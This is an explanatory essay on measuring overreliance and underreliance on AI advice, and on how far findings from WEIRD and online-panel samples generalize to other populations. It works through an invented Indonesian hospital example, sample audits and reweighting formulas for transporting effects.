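# WEIRD samples and how far findings on trust calibration in human-AI interaction generalize

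## What trust-calibration studies measure and why their samples matter

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an AI system and how reliable that system is. Psychologists and computer scientists study it by giving people a task, showing them an AI's advice and recording how they use it. They use the results to recommend warnings, explanations and other ways of presenting AI advice. Most participants have been Western and educated, and many take studies online for pay, but people almost everywhere use AI systems.

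Suppose a hospital group in Indonesia reads about an experiment in which a warning halved the rate at which American adults accepted wrong AI diagnoses. The group wants to know whether the warning would work for its own nurses, who are the *target population*, the people to whom it wants to apply the finding. The answer depends partly on what the experiment measured and partly on whether something about the American participants helped to produce the result.

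### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots and factory controllers. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined *trust* as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation where it might fail. A nurse who feels confident that the software will catch a fracture trusts it. *Reliance* is behaviour, what the person does with the advice. A nurse who sends a patient home because the software found no fracture has relied on it, whatever she felt about it. Lee and See separated the two because reliance also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

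*Overreliance* is following advice that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole. *Underreliance* is rejecting advice that is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning about a drug interaction. Both caused harm long before language models. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of underreliance, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

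People are well *calibrated* when their trust in a system, or their reliance on it, rises and falls with the system's reliability. For example, a well-calibrated driver follows a navigation app in the city, where it is nearly always right, and checks a map in the mountains, where the app is often wrong.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. For example, a pharmacist might enter the wrong dose proposed by the software even though the chart in front of him shows the right one. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to prefer human advice or one's own judgment to an algorithm that performs better. A typical example is a shop manager who sees a forecasting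 program miss once and goes back to guesses that miss more often.

A *calibration intervention* is a change to the interface, the procedure or the training that aims to match users' reliance on an AI to its reliability. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes one well-known kind, cognitive forcing, which withholds the AI's answer until the user has entered their own. *Trust repair* is what a system does after an error to restore trust. For example, a travel chatbot that gave the wrong departure time might display an apology and an explanation of the mistake.

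### The standard experiment

Most experiments in this field share one design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice at the right times, and 20 of them used a version of this design.

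Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran a typical study in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. Participants looked at ten photographs of crowds, guessed how many people were in each, saw an estimate and guessed again. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same estimates and only the label differed. Half the participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and the other half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people.

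Where the question has a fixed set of possible answers, researchers usually report a *switch rate*:

switch rate = (cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer) ÷ (cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's)

Somebody who disagrees with the AI 40 times at first, and moves to its answer in 30 of those cases, has a switch rate of 75%. Where the answer is a number, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance towards the advice that the person moves:

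weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If the first guess is 200, the advice 300 and the final guess 250, the weight is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. Zero means that the person ignored the advice and 1 that the person adopted it outright. Researchers drop the cases in which the first guess already equals the advice, since the denominator is then zero. (The absolute values also turn a move away from the advice into a positive number, so the formula means what it should only when people move towards it.)

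Neither measure shows whether the person was right to move toward the advice. In Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments, the advice was always the true count, so a weight of 1 would have been perfect. In their third, half of the estimates were twice the true count, and a weight of 1 on those estimates would have been overreliance. Participants gave the bad estimates less weight, by about 0.11 when the label named the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it named the algorithm. The experimenters could detect this difference only because they had separated good advice from bad.

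Standard experiments have people commit to an answer before they see the advice, as cognitive forcing does, so participants may already be more guarded than someone whose chatbot replies at once. The overreliance rates measured this way could easily be lower than those in everyday use.

### One user, 100 cases

Suppose an AI gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases. A user rejects the advice in 4 of those 80 cases, so her underreliance is 5%. She follows it in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, so her overreliance is 70%.

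Suppose she rates her trust in the system at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. That looks about right for a system that gets four in five cases right, but a user with faultless reliance might give the same answer. The rating describes the system as a whole, whereas overreliance depends on what she does in 20 particular cases. Counting how often people follow the advice would not be enough to measure overreliance either, as two other imaginary users show.

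| User | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Total followed | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 | 14 | 90 | 5% | 70% |
| Follows four times in five, at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| Tells right from wrong every time | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |

The random follower and the perfect judge both follow the advice exactly as often as the system is right, and both could sincerely give the system the same rating.

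Real users' behaviour can also differ from their trust ratings. In the think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. On a trust questionnaire, they would have appeared cautious. Interviews can show that this mismatch occurs but not how common it is.

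Users have trouble calibrating their trust partly because they seldom find out which advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes before answering again. When the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants went along with a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time.

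Analyzing right and wrong advice separately can also change the conclusion about whether an intervention works. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on people's readiness to follow advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When advice is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall rate of appropriate reliance, even if they get no better at spotting errors.

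The first answers allow a finer count still. Suppose that in 8 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, the user had already made the same mistake on her own and stuck to it. Then the advice misled her in only 6 of the 14 cases that count as overreliance. To separate such coincidences from real influence, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. In words:

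relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, advice right)

relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, advice wrong)

Her first answer was right in 12 of the 20 cases and she kept it in 6, so her relative self-reliance is 50%. When populations are compared, a group that finds the task harder will share more of the AI's mistakes by coincidence, so the simple count will make it look more overreliant than it is.

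### WEIRD samples and online panels

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called the typical research participant WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed experiments comparing populations on things psychologists had largely assumed to be universal. They concluded that results vary considerably between populations and that WEIRD participants are often at the extreme end of the range, which makes them poorly representative of other people.

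One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrow-like fins at their ends. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion. Another example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People in industrialized populations typically offer 40% to 50% and often reject offers below about 30%. People in some of the smallest-scale societies made low offers and did not reject them.

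Henrich and colleagues expected to find many similarities across populations and took no position on what causes the differences. They accepted WEIRD-only samples where the aim is to show that a phenomenon exists. By that standard, an experiment on American students can establish that people sometimes follow a machine against the evidence. It is much weaker evidence of how often nurses in Jakarta do so, or of what would stop them. Whether the WEIRD label picks out the differences that matter is a separate dispute.

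Participants in research on AI advice are more often members of an *online panel* than students. An online panel, such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), is a pool of people who take studies over the internet for pay. Members choose their studies and complete them on their own devices. Bogert and colleagues recruited on MTurk and paid $1.50 for the crowd-counting task, with a 50-cent bonus for the most accurate fifth of participants. Panels include people outside universities, but they still select for those who are comfortable earning small sums online.

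### How a sound experiment can mislead

A good experiment assigns people to conditions at random, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. This conclusion applies to the kind of people who took part. Generalizing to other people requires separating a *level*, how much people rely on AI, from an *effect*, how much a treatment changes that reliance.

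Bogert and colleagues conceded that their participants might be more comfortable with technology than the public, which might raise their overall level of reliance on algorithms. Yet they expected their main effect, that people increasingly favor the algorithm over the crowd as the task gets harder, to be "a universal effect". It may be. All three of their experiments found it at about the same size, but all three recruited from the same panel, so they don't show whether the effect holds in other populations.

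The general assumption that levels differ between populations but experimental effects generalize has failed in other research. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Some experimenters hid each player's choice even from themselves, to see whether people give less when nobody is watching. Henrich and colleagues report that this treatment had far smaller effects on non-student adults than on students, and sometimes had no effect on adults outside the United States. Even if the student experiments were sound, part of the effect they found was specific to students.

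The same thing could happen to the Indonesian hospital group. In an invented example, the warning lowers overreliance by 30 percentage points among people who are used to checking AI output against a second source, and has no effect on anyone else. The habit of checking is then an *effect modifier*, a characteristic that makes a treatment's effect larger or smaller. If 80% of the American panel has the habit, the experiment will find an average effect of 0.8 × 30, or 24 points. If 20% of the nurses have it, the average effect in the hospitals will be 0.2 × 30, or 6 points. Recruiting ten thousand more people from the same panel would make the 24-point estimate more precise but would not show how well the warning works for the nurses.

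## Find out who took part

A real paper on a warning like the one in the hospital example would report only the average effect in the American panel. The hospital group needs to know who was on that panel to guess how the warning would affect its own nurses.

Strictly, a result describes the *study population*, the people who were available and eligible to take part. Eligibility rules can make this group much narrower than a paper's title suggests. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which reports experiments on inappropriate reliance on AI assistance, recruited Prolific members in the United Kingdom and the United States who described themselves as fluent in English and had an approval rate of at least 99% from earlier studies. One of the two tasks also required an undergraduate degree. The other was medical diagnosis, for which the researchers wanted doctors. Prolific had few doctors, so the researchers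 settled for 20 per condition. They also excluded anyone whose unaided accuracy was close to guessing, in case the person had lied about being a doctor.

The hospital group would find this study more relevant than most because it tested clinicians. But those clinicians were British and American doctors who take paid studies online. Nurses in Jakarta differ from them in profession, country and probably working language.

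That paper at least gives the information. Many do not.

### User studies of AI explanations

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, examined 206 user studies of AI explanations published between January 2012 and July 2022. They looked for any information about participants' cultural background and accepted a country or just a region, such as "Europe", but 99 of the papers (48.1%) gave none.

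Of the other 107 papers, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD participants, 9 (8.4%) had only non-WEIRD participants and 11 (10.3%) had both. The United States appeared in 53 papers, China in 5 and India in 4. One paper mentioned Africa, without naming a country.

The 81.3% is 87 of the 107 papers that disclosed where their participants came from. Among all 206 papers, the share with only WEIRD participants could be anywhere from 42% (87 ÷ 206), if every undisclosed sample included people from elsewhere, to 90% ((87 + 99) ÷ 206), if none did. The true share is probably nearer the upper end, because researchers tend to leave out the country when readers will assume it anyway. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) notes that papers from CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, rarely stated the country when readers could assume it was the United States.

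Sampling one country is not a flaw if a paper limits its conclusions to that country, so Peters and Carman also coded how far each paper generalized. They called a paper *restricted* if all its claims were limited to the sample or the study population, through wording such as "our participants" or through the past tense. A single broader claim, such as "Users prefer X", made the paper *unrestricted*. One of their examples, about reliance, is the 2020 statement by Schmidt and colleagues that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". The restricted version is that participants often failed to trust an AI when they should have.

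By this rule, 75 of the 107 papers (70.1%) drew unrestricted conclusions, and 56 of those 75 had sampled a single country or region. Two coders from outside the project classified a quarter of the papers again and largely agreed.

The rule is strict, and a researcher who writes "users prefer" in an abstract may only be saving space. Peters and Carman answer that manuscripts go through several revisions, so researchers probably stand behind a broad claim that survives them. They also accept that a broad claim can be justified if there are reasons to think culture doesn't affect the result. But in 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that it might. This figure seems more telling than the 70.1%, because it doesn't depend on the grammar of one sentence.

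Peters and Carman found no sign that researchers matched the breadth of their claims to the diversity of their samples. Samples included both WEIRD and non-WEIRD participants in 7 of the 75 papers with unrestricted claims (9%) and 4 of the 32 with restricted claims (13%). The breadth of the claims had no significant link to either the type of sample (p = 0.51) or the number of countries (p = 0.59). With only 11 mixed samples, the tests could have missed a modest link, but readers can't assume that a paper with a broad conclusion had a diverse sample.

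Of 34 literature reviews of such user studies, 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling, and 28 drew conclusions without limiting them to the populations studied. Peters and Carman suspect that people in different cultures prefer different kinds of explanation, but none of the 206 studies had compared responses to the kinds they had in mind.

### Neighbouring fields

Linxen and colleagues went through 2,768 CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 that involved human participants. They could establish the country for 1,076 of them, in some cases only by combining a phrase like "local university" with the authors' addresses. Western countries supplied 73% of the samples. To show how far each country is over- or underrepresented, they calculated a ratio:

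representation ratio = (country's share of all samples) ÷ (country's share of the world's population)

The United States supplied 493 of the 1,507 samples, or 32.7%, and has 4.25% of the world's population, so its share of the samples was 7.7 times its share of the population. The same ratio was 0.23 for China and 0.21 for India. More than half of the world's countries had no samples.

Convenience is part of the reason. In 81% of the papers with a known country, the researchers recruited in a country where at least one of them worked. In papers that described education in enough detail, about 70% of participants were university students or graduates. But non-Western samples rose from 16% of the total in 2016 to 30% in 2020, so the five-year average may be a poor guide to newer papers. The Western skew was even stronger at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in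 computing, where 84% of papers from 2018 to 2022 focused on Western populations, according to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025).

The location of a study is an imperfect guide to its participants. A German university, for example, may recruit students from thirty countries. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, therefore counted locations and nationalities separately in 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction. Of the 272 locations they could identify, 74.6% were Western. Only 68 studies gave the number of participants of each nationality. Of their 9,977 participants, 79.2% were Western, including 6,363 Americans. The next largest group was the Japanese, with 1,138 participants.

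| Audit | What it covered | Country or nationality known | Western or WEIRD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Carman | 206 user studies of AI explanations, 2012–2022 | 107 (52%) | 81% of papers had only WEIRD participants |
| Linxen and colleagues | 2,768 CHI papers, 2016–2020 | 1,076 (39%) | 73% of samples |
| Seaborn and colleagues | 827 studies of human-robot interaction, 2006–2022 | 68 (8%) | 79% of participants |

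Peters and Carman suggest that the problem may be worse in research on explanations than in these neighbouring fields. The table is weak evidence for that because one percentage is of papers, one is of samples and one is of people, and a few large American studies could change the last one a lot.

"Non-Western" also covers a wide range of countries. About a fifth of the non-Western samples that Linxen and colleagues found came from Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan and South Korea, which are educated, industrialized, rich and democratic by the study's measures. An experiment in Tokyo widens the evidence, but its findings may not apply much better to a public hospital in Jakarta than those from Western samples.

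### Surveys of trust and experiments on reliance

Research on trust in AI looks less Western than one would expect from these audits. In one tally of the countries where researchers have studied it, the United States appears 146 times, China 121, India 50, Germany 31 and South Korea 30. Western countries account for only about half of the 626 entries. But all of Africa has only 7 entries, and Indonesia has 4.

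But much of this research asks people what they think or intend. The most common outcome in the same tally is *behavioral intention*, a person's stated likelihood of using a system, and 86 of its 138 entries came from Asia. Only seven entries concerned people's tendency to follow a system's recommendations. None of those seven came from a sample identified as Asian, although five had no continent recorded.

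The explanation studies, which showed participants an AI's output, also had a much stronger skew. Peters and Carman found 53 papers with American participants and 5 with Chinese ones. The skew therefore seems weaker in surveys of trust than in experiments on reliance, but the evidence is indirect. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Peters and Carman stopped searching in July 2022, whereas the tally includes 63 entries on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year.

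Two recent reviews are consistent with this picture but don't settle it. One of them, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), covered 33 studies of how design affects trust, published from January 2023 to June 2025. Eleven reported Western participants, four had only non-Western participants, and the other 18 fit neither description. Eleven of the 33 required participants to speak English. The reviewers call the pattern WEIRD, which is plausible, but the geographic evidence comes from fewer than half of the studies. Twenty-four of the studies used only self-reports as measures, and two used only behaviour.

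Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of whether people trust almost-human robots and characters less because they seem eerie. Sixteen had American participants, 15 took place in Europe and 12 in Asia, and none had a sample identified as African or Latin American. This spread is fairly even for the field, but in 42 of the studies people only looked at pictures, videos or transcripts, so they had no working system to rely on.

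The hospital group might therefore find an Indonesian survey of how much people say they trust medical AI, but it is much less likely to find an Indonesian experiment on whether a warning stops people from following wrong advice.

### What an online panel adds

Of the 206 explanation studies, 60 (29.1%) recruited on MTurk and 19 (9.2%) on Prolific. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific over MTurk, partly because Prolific's members are more diverse. That advice is reasonable, but the members of any panel differ from other people in their country in ways that a country label doesn't show.

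A sample described as representative can match the population in only a few respects. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) recruited 4,927 Prolific members to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. The sample still had too many people aged 25 to 44 and too few over 65, because Prolific struggled to fill the rarer categories in so large a sample. Matching on those three characteristics also doesn't make a sample representative in education, income or how often people use a chatbot.

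Language narrows the sample further. The participants in *SCOOTER* (2025), who evaluated material altered to fool AI systems, were Prolific members fluent in English. Few were citizens of Asian countries, while South Africans were noticeably overrepresented. They would make the sample look more diverse in an audit by country, but English-speaking South Africans who do paid online studies may have more in common with British panel members than with many other South Africans.

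Panel members also tend to be good with computers. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), an experiment on spotting dangerous links in emails, recruited Americans on Prolific, and 75% of them rated their familiarity with email scams at 4 or 5 on the scale provided. The paper cites earlier research that found Prolific participants use technology more, and know more about it, than the general population. In an experiment on AI advice, such people might be quicker to suspect an error, or more comfortable leaving the work to a machine.

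The same experiment admitted only people who had completed at least 50 earlier studies and had an approval rate of at least 95%. Researchers set rules like these to keep out careless participants, which probably works, but the rules also select people who are used to being studied. Someone who has done 50 studies has probably met trick questions before and may guess that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, whereas a nurse at the end of a night shift has no such reason to be on guard. If experienced participants are more suspicious for this reason, that is another reason to expect more overreliance in everyday use than in experiments, but none of these studies tested it.

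### When a chatbot writes the answers

Since chatbots became common, researchers have had to ask whether participants wrote their own answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. All participants lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes and pasting. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in passages from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 MTurk participants.

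The samples are small (8% of 50 is four people), and Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used AI. Some of the people they flagged may only have used it to tidy up their own prose. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain by chance or by the detection method. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use in a separate group of 50 Prolific members whom they had asked not to use it.

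Across the survey conditions that allowed pasting, only 67.4% of flagged participants passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the rest. The two groups also answered six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently. For example, flagged participants were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these answers came from a chatbot or from random clicking, but either would distort the results.

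A 2026 study that Prolific funded, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, produced a much lower estimate. The researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, as completed by software. Xu and Malkin instead counted people who got help with their answers, so both sets of figures could be right. Prolific owns the detection tool and employs two of the researchers. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because the company has not released the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, argue that warnings from Westwood and others overstate the danger to surveys.

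Both studies found MTurk far worse than Prolific. That difference alone would spoil a comparison between two countries if one sample came from MTurk and the other from Prolific. The date of an MTurk study therefore matters too. Bogert and colleagues' crowd-counting experiments also used MTurk, but they were published in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Outside help could especially distort results in the standard reliance experiment. If participants get their supposedly unaided first answers from a chatbot, the switch rate measures how often they replace one machine's answer with another's, rather than how readily they give up their own judgment.

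### Reading a participants section

- Write the study population down as one phrase, with the country, the panel or institution, the language and every eligibility rule. Put that phrase in place of "users" or "people" in the paper's main claim and see whether the claim still covers the target population.
- If the paper gives no country, look at the panel, the currency of the payment and where the researchers work. These are clues only, so record the country as unknown if they don't settle it.
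- Keep country of residence, nationality and first language apart. A paper may report one and leave readers to assume the others.
- Compare age, education, occupation and experience with AI with those of the target population. If the paper calls its sample representative, find out in which respects.
- Check whom the researchers excluded after collecting the data, how many there were and why.
- For online studies since late 2022, look for the dates of data collection and for any check on AI-written answers.
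- Note whether participants rated their trust, stated an intention or acted on advice that was sometimes wrong. Only the last of these measures overreliance.
- Look for a reason to expect the same result in other populations. If the paper offers none, the wording of its conclusion is no substitute.

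## Work out which differences could change the result

Participants usually differ from the target population in many ways. The panel members may be younger than the Indonesian nurses, better paid, more fluent in English and more used to chatbots. None of these differences changes the result if the warning helps everyone equally, because any panel would then show the same effect.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) studied why convenience samples, made up of people who are easy to recruit, tend to give the same average effects as nationally representative ones. They examined subgroups in 27 pairs of survey experiments, each an original and its replication, with 101,745 responses in all. With some exceptions, the treatments had similar effects on different kinds of respondents.

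But a nationally representative sample covers only one country, and answering a survey is not much like overruling a machine. Research closer to everyday behaviour is less reassuring. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) point out that a nudge's effect can vary in size across settings and populations, which makes it hard to identify nudges that work. *On the Transportability of Laboratory Results* reports four studies of fairness, trust and reciprocity games played for money. Neither the rates of behaviour nor the exact differences between game situations carried over beyond the specific versions studied.

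### Level, effect and mechanism

The hospital group could carry over three different claims from the American experiment. One is about the level of reliance, one is about the effect of the warning, and one is about the *mechanism*, the process by which the warning produces its effect. Any of them can hold in Jakarta while another fails. These invented figures show how levels and effects can come apart:

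| Population | Wrong advice followed without the warning | With the warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American panel | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Nurses in hospital A | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Nurses in hospital B | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

Nurses at hospital A already rely on AI to a different degree than the American panel, but they show the same effect. The effect is much smaller at hospital B, even though nurses there rely on AI as much as the panel does. A study that measured only existing reliance would therefore find hospital A unusual and miss that the American result doesn't hold at hospital B.

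Whether two effects count as the same also depends on whether they are measured as differences or ratios. A fall of 20 points halved the American rate but cut the rate in hospital A by only a third. If the warning halves overreliance everywhere, hospital A should end up at 30%, and if it takes off 20 points everywhere, at 40%. We can't tell from the American experiment alone which to expect. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023), a paper on which kind of effect measure is easiest to generalize, describes a way to avoid choosing. Researchers can carry over the expected outcomes with and without the treatment for each kind of person, then calculate the difference or the ratio. This requires the stronger assumption that similar people in the two populations would rely on AI equally without the warning.

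Readers need to know whether a paper reports relative changes or percentage points. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), showing people a description of the AI's values reduced reliance by 20.1% on average. This is a relative change, so if reliance was low at the start, it fell by far fewer than 20.1 percentage points. The researchers also used relative changes to explore the effect separately among Indian and American participants, because the two groups are known to behave differently with AI even without an intervention.

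The same mechanism can produce opposite effects in different populations. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) compared how much of an AI's draft Japanese and American participants kept. Some drafts were high-context, leaving much for the reader to infer, which the researchers treated as the Japanese norm. Others were low-context, or more explicit, which they treated as the American norm. Japanese participants had an average reliance score of 0.904 with high-context drafts and 0.869 with low-context ones, while Americans scored 0.937 and 0.945.

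A high-context style raised reliance by 0.035 among the Japanese participants and lowered it by 0.008 among the Americans. Both results would follow if people keep more of a draft when its style is familiar. A company that applied this mechanism would match the style to each country, rather than give everyone high-context drafts as the Japanese result alone might suggest. The American evidence is weak, because a difference of 0.008 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.689). The Americans also kept nearly all of both drafts, which left little room for a difference.

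A mechanism may also depend on something that is missing in the new setting. If the warning works by sending people to a second source, it will do little for a nurse on a night shift who has nobody to ask and no time to look anything up.

### Reweight the effect for the target population

If researchers know how a treatment affects each kind of person, they can estimate its average effect in a population with a different mix of people:

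effect in the target population = sum over all groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an intervention cuts overreliance by 12 percentage points among frequent AI users and by 2 points among first-time users. Experience with AI is then an effect modifier. In a panel with 80% frequent users and 20% first-time users, the average effect is (0.8 × 12) + (0.2 × 2) = 10 points. In a target population with 30% frequent users and 70% first-time users, the average effect is (0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 2) = 5 points.

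With two groups, the gap between the panel and the target is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in effects. Here that is (0.8 − 0.3) × (12 − 2) = 5 points. If either difference is zero, so is the gap. Degtiar and Rose (2021) give the general version in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*. When a study and its target differ only in their people, the study's average is biased only if people's likelihood of taking part is correlated with how they respond. A panel can therefore be much younger than the target without biasing the average, if young and old people respond alike.

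Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate the formula by applying the results of an experiment in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. The effect at each age comes from the Los Angeles experiment and the share of people at each age comes from New York, so no experiment in New York is needed. The hospital group could likewise use a short questionnaire to find the share of its nurses at each frequency of AI use.

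The effects within groups are harder to get and can be very imprecise. Suppose the panel had 500 members, and the experiment estimated the effect to within 4 points for the 400 frequent users and to within 8 points for the 100 first-time users. The average effect in the panel is 10 points, give or take 3.6. The reweighted effect is 5 points, give or take 5.7, because the less precise estimate, from first-time users, now gets 70% of the weight. An intervention that clearly worked in the panel might therefore do nothing in the target population. Adding first-time users to the experiment would narrow the range much more than adding frequent users would.

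### When the formula fails

Besides a sound original experiment, Degtiar and Rose list three main conditions. The first is that researchers have measured every effect modifier that differs between the two populations. If frequent users in the panel write code with AI and frequent users among the nurses mostly chat with it, the figure of 12 points may not apply to the nurses. For an average effect, it is enough that the effect is the same within each group, so the nurses' levels of reliance can differ from the panel's.

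The second condition is that the treatment and the outcome measure are the same in both places. A translated warning may be blunter than the original, or may appear on a small phone screen. Taking part must also not change how people respond, and one person's treatment must not affect another's behaviour. Panel members work alone, but a nurse who has seen the warning may tell others on the ward about it.

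The third condition is that every group in the target population had some chance of taking part in the study. It fails whenever eligibility rules exclude a group. Degtiar and Rose give the example of a doctor reading about a cancer trial whose participants may have included no African Americans.

Suppose the panel admitted only fluent English speakers, but 30% of the nurses don't read English. Of all the nurses, another 30% are frequent users who read English, and the remaining 40% are first-time users who read English. The formula gives (0.3 × 12) + (0.4 × 2) = 4.4 points, plus 0.3 times the effect on nurses who don't read English, which nobody has measured. If that effect could be anywhere from −10 points (the warning confuses people and they rely on the AI more) to 12, the average could range from 1.4 to 8.0 points.

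*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* suggests narrowing the question to people who would have met the study's criteria. For the 70% of nurses who read English, the answer is 4.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 6.3 points. That answer is legitimate as long as the hospital group doesn't apply it to the other 30%. The group could also extrapolate, for example by assuming that the effect changes steadily with fluency and extending that trend beyond the people tested. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) develops a method for such gaps and applies it to a trial of treatments for opioid use disorder. But every method requires assumptions about the missing group, and a small experiment with nurses who don't read English may be easier to defend.

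Reweighting also can't adjust for country if all the panel members are American and all the nurses are Indonesian, because the panel has no Indonesians to give more weight to. It can adjust only for differences that also exist within the panel, such as experience with AI. If the nurses respond differently because of Indonesian liability rules or the way their hospitals are run, reweighting won't account for that.

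The formula can also go wrong when researchers group people by a stand-in for the real modifier. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that nobody recorded age in the two cities, only language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't itself affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers are more proficient because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn earlier, the result already applies and reweighting would introduce an error. The proficiency data could look the same in both cases, so researchers need to know why proficiency differs before they can decide whether to reweight. In the hospital example, fluency in English could be a stand-in for education or experience with AI.

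Grouping people by something the treatment changes causes a further error. Researchers can reasonably group people by whether they habitually checked AI output before the experiment, but not by whether they checked it during the experiment, because the warning is supposed to increase checking. If they grouped people by checking during the experiment, the weights would have to be the shares of nurses who would check after seeing the warning, and a survey of nurses who have never seen it can't supply those.

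Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper that lists its American-only sample as a limitation has declared a threat, but readers still don't know what would have to be true of other people for the result to hold. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* makes a similar argument about cross-cultural research, proposing that researchers draw explicit causal models to work out which comparisons are informative, instead of just listing threats and collecting large datasets.

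### Candidate modifiers for reliance on AI

A characteristic can make an American result misleading for the nurses only if it differs between the two populations and also changes the effect. These five are worth checking:

- **Experience with AI.** Reliance does vary with experience, as research on automation bias shows. The direction of any change in the *effect* is harder to guess. People who have often caught a chatbot making mistakes may not need a warning, or they may be the only ones who know what to do with it.
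- **Expertise in the task.** A warning to double-check helps only people who can recognize a wrong answer when they look again. It could make others reject good advice and bad advice alike.
- **Language.** Reading in a second language takes effort that could otherwise go into checking, and a translation may change the treatment itself. The email experiment offers some evidence that style affects reliance, at least among its Japanese participants, but it did not test whether people caught wrong advice.
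- **Deference to authority.** Junior staff may treat the software's output as the hospital's official view and hesitate to overrule it. They may also take a warning more seriously if it comes from the hospital.
- **Quality of the available human alternative.** A nurse with a radiologist down the hall can act on a warning by asking. In a clinic with no specialist, an AI that is right four times in five may be the best advice available, and a warning that lowers reliance across the board could do harm.

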